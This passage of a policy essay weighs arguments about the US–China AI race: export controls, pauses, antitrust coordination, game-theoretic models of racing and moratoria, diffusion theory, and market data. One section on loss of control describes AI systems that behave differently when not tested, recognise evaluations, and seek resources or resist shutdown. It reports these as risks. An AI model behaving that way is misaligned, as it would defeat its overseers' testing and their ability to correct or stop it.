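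Between the cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and λ, at 0.9, lies between them. The leader is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. Racing is worth 0.345 to it, measured against its initial profit. If it slows to the speed of safety and the follower also slows down after catching up, slowing down is worth about 0.370 by their formulas. But if the follower keeps racing and the leader has to race again, slowing down is worth only 0.340.

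In this model, a lead does buy time. Only the more capable firm creates risk, so a leader that slows down keeps everyone safe until the follower catches up. With a lead of 0.1, that takes 0.2 units of time. However, a longer lead does not make the leader more willing to wait. Between the cutoffs, the leader benefits from slowing down only because the follower will later slow down too, and a longer lead delays the follower's slowdown. With the numbers above, slowing down immediately beats racing forever only if the lead is below about 0.29.

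Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, one can race unnoticed and build a lasting advantage before its rival reacts. When risk is intermediate, pacing can then last only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposes could help. The United States and China would need a comparable way to check each other's laboratories.

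Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profit, and suggest only in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their model has no export controls, but one could represent them by lowering the follower's top speed. If that speed fell from 1 to 0.8, the leader's 0.1 advantage would last 0.33 units of time instead of 0.2.

### How long a pause the lead allows

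Suppose the leading American developer is one month ahead of a domestic rival and four months ahead of a Chinese one. The leader can pause for only one month before the domestic rival catches up. It can use the other three months of the American lead only if the domestic firms coordinate.

| Chinese rival's distance behind | Usable pause if American firms act separately | Usable pause if they coordinate |
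|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 8 months | 1 month | 8 months |

Controls that doubled China's lag would let domestic developers extend a coordinated pause by four months, but they would not let the leading developer pause any longer on its own. Domestic competition can therefore eliminate the safety benefit of holding back a foreign rival.

Coordination is also awkward for the second American firm, because the Chinese company would overtake it after three months if both American firms stopped at once. The second firm might agree only if it could first keep developing for a month, catch up with the leader and then pause with it for three. The most advanced model would still not improve for four months. But competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and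 he suggests limited exemptions from antitrust law for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

Slowing down instead of stopping does not lengthen the total delay. At half speed, the leader's four-month lead lasts eight months, but the leader makes four months of progress in that time, so it is delayed by four months, the same as if it had stopped. As long as the follower keeps its speed, the leader cannot delay by more than its lead without falling behind.

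This is a problem for Amodei, who hopes for an extra year or two. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, even perfect coordination among American companies would gain a year at most. More time would require a wider gap or an agreement with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require international coordination.

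The follower may slow down if the leader stops, though. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in a leader's slipstream, because they can learn from American models' outputs, use methods that American companies have already proved, and buy training data months later at a lower price. If the leader's pause halved their speed, the four-month lead in the example would last eight months, all of it real delay. The size of this effect is uncertain, because ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies would be about twice as far behind without such help depends partly on scarce evidence about distillation.

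The benefit of a pause also depends on what the leader pauses. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial". But Lifland's group estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, although he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. He expects a longer delay from a rule Amodei wants Congress to pass, which would bar a new frontier model from helping to develop later ones for 60 to 90 days. Applied to every improvement from January 2027, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The example above counts months in which capabilities stand still, and a company can announce a six-week delay without coming close to stopping them for six weeks.

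### What else has to be true

For a protected lead to buy time, the controls have to widen the gap, or at least stop it from closing. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic also attributes the democracies' lead in computing power partly to the controls. But how long a developer can wait depends on the gap between models. A large advantage in chips would not help if rivals made up for it by copying, or if the controls led them to build a competitive chip industry sooner.

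The leader also has to use the time it gains for safety, and some prominent supporters of controls do not want it to slow down. Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that America must win the AI race. Feith wants strict export controls and light regulation at home. This policy is consistent, but it could preserve the whole lead without adding any time for safety.

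Even a company that wants to slow down may not do so overall. Anthropic says it has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. But one group found that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

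Finally, the case assumes that the follower won't respond by cutting its own safety work. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, the follower's haste does no harm because only the most capable model creates risk. But a weaker model with poor safeguards could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. If Chinese developers skipped tests to make up for a shortage of chips, they could undo some of the benefit of American caution.

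The controls could also make an agreement less likely. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing used that phrase for Amodei’s September plan. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, controls that gained a few months but ruined the chance of an agreement would not be worth it.

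### The objection that AI companies profit from controls

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, whose models often cost a fraction as much and threaten to take customers from it and OpenAI (NDTV). Controls that hold those developers back protect Anthropic's revenue. Critics have made similar complaints about its other proposals. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that regulation only large companies can afford to follow lets incumbents write the rules and keep others out (Freedom Bunker). A Fudan University article examines the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy positions. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions that the September essay can be read as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, though he chooses to take Amodei at his word.

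Defenders can reply that an argument may be sound even if the person making it profits from it. Lifland, who does not work for an AI developer, also wants to slow China down if negotiations fail. The other side has commercial interests too, since Nvidia earns money from selling chips to China. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission.

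That last reply is a weak defence of export controls. Giving up part of its lead may show that Anthropic is sincere about slowing down, but chip controls mostly burden other companies, and the claim comes from Anthropic itself. Readers can reasonably give the company's word little weight on whether the controls work and rely on independent measurements instead.

The conflict of interest is sharper in domestic coordination. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could extend a one-month pause to four months, but it could also protect them from competition. The case for an antitrust exemption would be stronger if the agreement committed them to specific safety work and let outside evaluators publish their findings.

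## The case that AI rivalry has no final winner

Advocates of winning the race and advocates of a protected lead both think it matters a great deal who builds the most capable AI first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, came to doubt this by studying earlier industrial revolutions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that gained most from a major new technology was the one that spread it through its whole economy, whether or not that country had led in inventing it. If AI follows that pattern, the rivalry has no final winner, because adoption takes decades and one country's progress does not stop another's.

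### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding's argument is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers. They keep improving for a long time, have uses in nearly every industry and work best when combined with other inventions. As a result, their benefits come slowly. Factories got most of the productivity benefits of electricity only after rebuilding their power systems to give each machine its own motor, according to *Engines of Power* (2021).

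The rival "leading sector" theory holds that a country rises by monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing industries. Ding compares the two theories across three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because it trained many engineers and mechanics, partly through evening lectures, and mechanised a wide range of industries. In the second, Germany had the outstanding chemical industry, but the United States spread machine tools more widely and became the leading economy. In the third, Japan was ahead in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States, but its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that Japan kept pace with the United States in industries that produced information technology but fell far behind in those that used it.

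A country that starts late can pull ahead if it adopts a technology faster. Suppose a technology raises productivity by half wherever people adopt it. Country A gets it three years before country B, but it spreads to another 2 per cent of A's economy each year and another 4 per cent of B's. B catches up six years after A started. Twenty years after A started, the technology has raised productivity by 20 per cent in A and 34 per cent in B. A's head start would settle the contest only if A used those first six years to do something irreversible, such as disarming B.

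Ding's historical evidence is open to dispute. Britain pioneered much of the machinery it spread, so its success fits both theories, and Ding's argument therefore depends heavily on Japan's failure. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) contains reviews of the book and Ding's reply. One reviewer, David Kang, objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States and was unwilling to reform its economy. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71 per cent of America's, and its output per head about 85 per cent.

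Those two figures can't be based on the same prices. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so at 85 per cent of American output per head, its total output would have been only about 43 per cent of the American total. The higher figure for total output presumably reflects the strong yen of the time. Kang's objection therefore still has some merit, and slow adoption may be only one of the reasons Japan fell behind.

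Daniel Drezner mainly objects that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will become general-purpose. Ding points to attempts to measure this early, such as counting how many patent fields mention a technology. Drezner also argues that the theory leaves out politics and does little to explain who loses from adoption and might resist it.

The bigger worry with AI is how fast it could spread. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also among the reviewers, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own adoption. If an AI system could rebuild a company's software and take over its routine work, latecomers would have less time to catch up than the decades they have had in the past.

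Adoption also depends on access. As Asia Times points out, whatever a country adopts still has to be invented. This did not hold back the United States or Germany, because they could use inventions from abroad. But if the inventing country keeps its best models and chips at home, its lead in invention can become a lead in adoption. Ding regards the American chip controls as an attempt to monopolise innovation, a mistake he attributes to leading-sector thinking. But chips run models as well as train them, so a shortage could also slow a rival's adoption, which means his theory gives less reason to dismiss the controls than he suggests.

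Rivalry still remains. Ding himself writes of an "AI diffusion race" that the United States is well placed to win, and only one country can have the leading economy. But the runner-up keeps its gains, as Britain did when it electrified its factories even though it lost first place.

### Interchangeable models

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for much of his career, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI models are becoming a commodity, with many suppliers and little to tie a customer to any of them. The most popular model among users of Cursor, an American programming tool, changed almost every month in 2025. Cursor later presented a model as its own that turned out to be adapted from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Chan (2026) reports in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Airbnb's customer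 service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive called fast, capable and inexpensive.

Once a model is good enough for a task, buyers tend to choose on price. DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents to process a million tokens (the fragments of text that models work with), while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs 2 dollars and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). When an American company switches to the Chinese model, the American developer loses a sale, but the American customer saves most of what it was paying. If the customer runs the open-weight version on its own servers, DeepSeek may earn nothing.

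The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a platform through which developers send work to models from many companies. Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026) reports token counts that the broadcaster CNBC obtained for companies in the United States, Europe and 82 other countries. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* also uses token counts, but only for American companies. For one week in October, The Dong-A Ilbo counts requests, while *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, counts tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) gives the token count for late November.

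| Period in 2026 | What the figure counts | Chinese models' share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Tokens, companies in several regions | 6–13% | Exame |
| July | Tokens, American companies | About 58% | Wallstreetcn |
| Week of 14 September | Tokens, companies in several regions | 57–67% | Exame |
| 5–11 October | Requests, all developers | About 48% | The Dong-A Ilbo |
| 5–11 October | Tokens, all users | At least 50% | Global Times |
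| 16–22 November | Tokens, all users | At least 53% | Yicai Global |

The rise is large on every measure, but the early figures are uncertain. Wallstreetcn reports that the share among American companies had tripled since mid-January, which implies about 19 per cent in mid-January, well above the figures for February.

The size of the Chinese lead depends on the counting method. Global Times compares 86.7 trillion tokens for Chinese models with 19 trillion for American ones, but the platform processed 172 trillion in total that week. The two figures appear to cover only the nine most-used models, the group Yicai Global describes in November. If so, they omit a long list of less popular models, many of them American. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 per cent of requests that week, not far behind the Chinese developers.

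OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* (2026) warns that many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the large cloud providers and so never appear in OpenRouter's data. Developers who choose OpenRouter, which makes switching easy, probably switch more than others do. On OpenRouter itself, turnover has been rapid. JDN found that Elon Musk's xAI was the largest provider from September to November 2025 and later fell out of the top five, while DeepSeek rose from seventh place in March 2026 to first in June.

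Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue. If DeepSeek and GPT-6.1 Sol each processed half of all input tokens at the prices above, DeepSeek would earn about 7 per cent of the revenue. Token counts are an even poorer guide to strategic advantage, because a developer could keep its best model for its own research, where it might matter most, and no platform would count those tokens.

The figures could even describe a market that is tipping towards a new winner. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group imagines a 2035 in which the United States and its partners face either "winning" or "game over". It argues that they can keep their edge only by pooling demand and production to match China's scale. Frequent changes at the top suggest that no provider has locked in its users so far, but they do not rule out that one eventually will.

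### Whether the two countries want the same thing

Countries are only in a race if they share a goal, and several writers deny that the United States and China do. Chan told a House of Representatives committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outdo expert humans in almost every field. They want AI to be widely adopted, which the AI Plus programme promotes, and China's latest five-year plan gives priority to robots and other physical uses. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, similarly contrasts China's aims with the American story of a desperate race to superintelligence.

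However, much of the apparent difference between Chinese and American goals could come from a difference in resources. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to a shortage of chips and capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A country that wanted AGI but lacked the computing power would probably also build small, cheap models and look for other ways to compete.

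Chinese companies' ambitions also overlap with American ones. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Chinese developers are working on programming and on long tasks that a model completes by itself. AI would need these abilities to speed up its own development. Beijing's limits on H200 imports remain better evidence of different priorities.

American goals are mixed too. The White House wants exports and adoption as well as the most capable models. Some talk of a race also serves other purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry has used rivalry with China to argue for lighter regulation and military partnerships, though it accepts that some advocates are sincere.

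Graylin compares AI rivalry to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone catches nothing. He thinks the United States is pursuing superintelligence, the stag, by itself while China takes the smaller gains it can secure alone. But the comparison assumes that neither country can build superintelligence without the other, which is the point in dispute.

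Having different goals for AI would not guarantee that states coexist peacefully. If the United States built an AI system for scientific research that could also disable Chinese air defences, China would have reason to fear it whatever its own plans were. Two countries that both want to cure cancer, however, need not be rivals. Whether states are rivals depends on how one side's success affects the other, which varies from one use of AI to another.

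### Sorting the contest by domain

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate AI races between the two countries, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations and to bring it into the economy. Some are much closer to zero-sum than others.

Military position is the clearest case of zero-sum competition. If American AI learned to track China's missile submarines, American power would grow by roughly as much as China's ability to deter an attack shrank. Even here, a war would leave both countries worse off, so they still share an interest in avoiding one.

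Advanced chips are close to zero-sum in the short run. TSMC can make only so many in a year, and a processor that goes to a data centre in Shanghai cannot go to one in Texas. Over several years, supply can grow. According to a Nikkei report that Chan cites, Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their annual output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) to 100,000 within one or two years.

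Market shares add up to 100 per cent, but the market can grow. JDN found that monthly use of OpenRouter rose from about 21 trillion tokens in September 2025 to more than 380 trillion eleven months later. A company whose share halved over that period would still have processed about nine times as many tokens as before.

A patient benefits equally from medical AI whether it was developed in the United States or China, so one country's success also helps patients in the other. In USCNPM's *Winners Can't Take All in AI*, the information scientist Meicen Sun reports that AI catches 64 per cent of lesions that radiologists had missed.

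Both countries can also gain from science. Sun cites a study of 350,000 scientists and five million AI papers, in which American and Chinese researchers both had more impact when they wrote together. Some of that difference may arise because the best researchers attract foreign partners most easily. Economic growth is positive-sum too, as in the Airbnb example, where a cheap Chinese model lowers an American company's costs.

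Accidents and misuse by third parties threaten both countries. Chan warns that a criminal could split a job between American and Chinese models to avoid detection, because each company would see only its own part. In that case, either country's precautions would also protect the other. Some such cooperation already exists. Sun worked on a project led by American and Chinese scientists that used cryptography to screen for hazardous DNA. Such screening could help prevent biological attacks.

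The standard reply is that dual use makes AI's civilian and military effects hard to separate. Chips serve both purposes, a model that designs medicines might also design poisons, and economic growth pays for weapons. *Engines of Power* applies the theory of general-purpose technologies to armed forces as well as to economies. A government that fears its rival may therefore treat even the rival's medical breakthroughs as military losses.

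The reply is right about the connection, but the connection does not make every domain zero-sum. Suppose a joint project would bring each country civilian benefits worth 10, but would also give China's armed forces an advantage that harms the United States by 4. The United States would still have a net gain of 6. If the military harm were 12, the United States would have a net loss of 2 and should refuse. When both armed forces benefit equally, the effects on their relative position may cancel out.

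The delay in turning AI capability into military power also matters. Graylin notes that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to certify a model for classified work, and cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old model. He thinks Chinese agencies face fewer delays, which would make a civilian advance shared by both countries more useful to China's armed forces at first.

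Governments therefore have to judge each project by its likely military effect, and they will sometimes get it wrong. A method for screening DNA orders gives a rival's armed forces very little, but a better way to train large models could help them almost as much as it helps hospitals.

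## The case that racing harms both sides

A country gains nothing by building the most powerful AI first if nobody can control it. Opponents of racing think such a loss of control could happen and that hurrying makes it more likely. In their view, each government speeds up for fear of the other, even though both could suffer the resulting disaster.

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A state may race and still lose, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of what the winner builds. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but the third is new.

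### How the winner could lose control

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. They can see what a system does but mostly not why, and many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. A system that passed its tests might therefore act differently in use, particularly since leading systems can often detect when they are being tested. A capable system could have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown even if it were not hostile, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off.

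Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50 per cent chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large threat to human survival or that they pose none.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why a race would raise the risk. A test that reveals a dangerous fault is useful only if the developer can then stop, which is hard to do in a race. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it, half as long if the pace of development doubles.

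Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them as assistants, so slower progress would delay safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that laws, treaties and public debate do not speed up just because AI development does. A richer industry could also make up for the shorter time by doing more safety research in parallel, but only if competition did not divert researchers and chips to making models more capable.

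A race could end in war before anyone built superintelligence, because a government that believed its rival was months from a decisive strategic advantage might attack the rival's data centres. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that zero-sum thinking in Washington raises the risk of conflict, possibly over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over computer research, partly because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But officials who dismiss it are also unlikely to guard against losing control of it.

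### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) compare global competition over AI to a stag hunt, as Graylin does. The game comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters do best by helping to catch the stag if they trust the others, and by going after smaller prey alone if they don't. The earlier example of two states choosing between care and racing works the same way, as long as neither state minds the other's gains.

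In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player gains by cheating even when the other is certain to cooperate. If a state would still want to race when it fully trusted its rival to hold back, an agreement needs penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Otherwise, each side needs only enough evidence that the other will keep its word.

Babic and Wong base their comparison to a stag hunt on the fact that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, as DeepSeek's freely available models show. The "stag" is partly the commercial benefit that both countries can enjoy and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as a military escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

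This argument works well for commercial AI but less well for superintelligence, which might bring military superiority, something only one country can have. Whether restraint is a stag hunt depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone, and Babic and Wong do not estimate that gain.

### Whether racing is in a state's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that it is not. They begin with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then change them in two steps. The first three columns below are theirs, and the last adds a stag hunt for comparison.

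| What a state gets | Supporters' view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The supporters' numbers form a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because it makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage. A country might need a large lead in AI to dominate the others, and rivals could keep the lead small through theft or sabotage.

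The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. With the paper's final numbers, a state gets 3 against a restrained rival whether it races or not, and against a racing rival it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

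Their broader argument offers two ways to close this gap. They expect cooperation to bring its own benefits, which would raise the value of mutual restraint above 3. Their first step lowers only the value of a mutual race, but a lone racer also hurries and so risks losing control of its AI. Lowering the lone racer's payoff as well would produce a real stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no state is certain to race, and that a state which races makes its rival more likely to do the same. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race. In 2025 they saw few signs of a full race, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. The tighter American chip rules of late 2026 are a sign of such a race.

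### The moratorium game

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive the payoffs from explicit assumptions instead. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for the sake of safety. If both make the same choice, the more capable state wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the capability gap between them and σ is technological uncertainty. If the gap is zero, each has an even chance.

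A state that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1 and causes no catastrophe. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where the race boost B equals (1 − *s*)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that races while an equally matched rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

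A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all. A catastrophe costs both states C. The table shows the payoffs for two equally capable states at three values of C. W is 1 throughout, so a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C.

| What a state gets | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
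|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. A lone racer then gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57, which is more than the 0.50 it would get by pausing. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races. The states are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would be better off with a moratorium but neither has an interest in keeping to it.

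When C is 4, each state prefers to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races, as in a stag hunt. A moratorium is in both states' interest if each thinks there is at least a 31 per cent chance that the other will keep to it. When C is 2, that chance must be at least 79 per cent. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

In general, a state prefers to join a pausing rival if

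C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − *s*) − 1,

where P is the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. For the equal states in the table, the threshold is about 1.6. It falls to 0.8 if W is 0.7 instead of 1, since there is less to gain by winning. Pausing against a rival that races requires a much higher C, of about 8.9 in the table's case.

The result can differ when one side is ahead. If the leader's advantage, Δ, is 0.2, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning. If C is also 2, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, because it is likely to win anyway and has little reason to risk a catastrophe. But the follower will race, since that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. This complicates the case for protecting a lead, because a larger lead can make the leader willing to pause but the follower less willing.

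The model favours a moratorium in one important respect, because it assumes that pausing removes all risk and that one of the states still wins. In the model, a pause is therefore a safer route to superintelligence. The payoffs above do not cover a permanent ban, which would give neither state the prize. They also include no outcome in which superintelligence proves impossible, although Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether it is possible.

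They claim only that the perceived cost is rising, not that governments already put C above the threshold. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023 and to polling in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety on his first day back in office, so governments do not reliably come to share the public's concern. The polling came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the paper's authors. Leonard Dung also co-wrote the three academic papers this case relies on most, so they should not count as three independent judgements.

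### Companies and the idea of a race

In a 2026 study, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue that Washington came to believe in the AI race partly because companies profited from promoting it. One of them summarised the study for Transformer.

Their examples go back to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts, worth up to $10 billion in Palantir's case. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the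 lead on AI". In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

Other researchers describe the same pattern. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses at Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 often invoked hostility between countries, and that several senators then linked unrestricted development to American values. Lawfare reports that the leader of a technology trade group used similar terms to defend a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

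This is good evidence of what companies said and wanted, but weaker evidence that they changed policy, because officials who already feared China might have awarded the same contracts and opposed the same rules. The companies also disagree. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei called selling chips to China "mortgaging our future as a country", while Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, wanted American technology to spread abroad. This suggests there was no single campaign, although each position suits the company that holds it.

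Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer, whose main funder also paid for research centres that helped shape the Biden administration's chip controls. The study criticises the thinking behind those controls, so the connection does not obviously favour its conclusions.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to AGI even though China is not. If so, a treaty with China would remove an excuse for racing but leave the companies competing with each other. Restraint would also require domestic regulation, which many of the companies resist by citing competition with China.

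### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the common argument that safety rules help a rival the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts for the sake of argument that states are competing for security and asks whether removing the rules would make them more secure. It would do so only if a burst of speed produced a lasting lead, regulation slowed innovation substantially, and the extra speed added more to security than the lost safeguards would have.

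Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that deregulates would give up lasting protection for a temporary advantage. He argues that clear rules help companies plan, and that environmental standards encouraged electric carmakers such as Tesla and BYD. He expects that without rules, AI will make propaganda and cyberattacks easier in the near term and biological weapons easier later, and will eventually escape human control. If every country deregulates to keep up, each becomes more exposed to the others' unsafe models as well as its own.

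Anyone who expects the lead to stay short will find his first point hard to answer. But rapid copying also limits what national regulation can achieve. If American companies had to remove dangerous biological knowledge from their models, a terrorist could use a foreign open-weight model instead. Some safeguards avoid this problem. For example, a laboratory that screens orders for hazardous DNA can stop a buyer no matter which model they used.

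The evidence on innovation is less convincing because much of it comes from environmental regulation, as Abiri acknowledges. Carmakers had years to adapt to new standards, whereas a few months' delay could matter a great deal in AI if progress is accelerating. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. On that estimate, American developers could use some of that computing power for safety and still have far more than their rivals.

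### Verification and disagreement about the danger

Even a government that wants a moratorium needs to know whether its rival is complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre that serves ordinary customers can also train a forbidden model, and nobody can measure AI capabilities precisely. Better algorithms may eventually allow developers to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, giving inspectors far more to watch. In June, Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, although the two countries have since discussed the subject. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objects that an American pause without a Chinese one would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report.

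Defenders of restraint can reply that verification doesn't have to be perfect. In the moratorium game with a C of 4, inspections that made each state 40 per cent confident that the other was complying would be enough. A moratorium needs less trust when the potential catastrophe is worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated substantially during the Cold War, though they admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement on AI.

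They also consider a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for restraining a rival without trusting it. Each state would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, by cyberattack if possible and otherwise by force. This might slow both sides for a time. But if data centres became secure against hackers, states could threaten only missile strikes, and a false report about what a rival was training could then start a war.

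Inspections would not persuade a government to pause if it thought disaster was unlikely. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction itself is often around 5 per cent. If racing gave the same boost in speed but only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state in the equal contest above would race against a pausing rival unless C was at least 38. At that value, catastrophe is 38 times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

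Some governments might still hesitate at those odds, because defeat, unlike human extinction, would probably leave most of their people alive. But a leader who saw defeat as almost as bad as extinction would put C close to zero and race even if the risk were large. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks and colleagues use to warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

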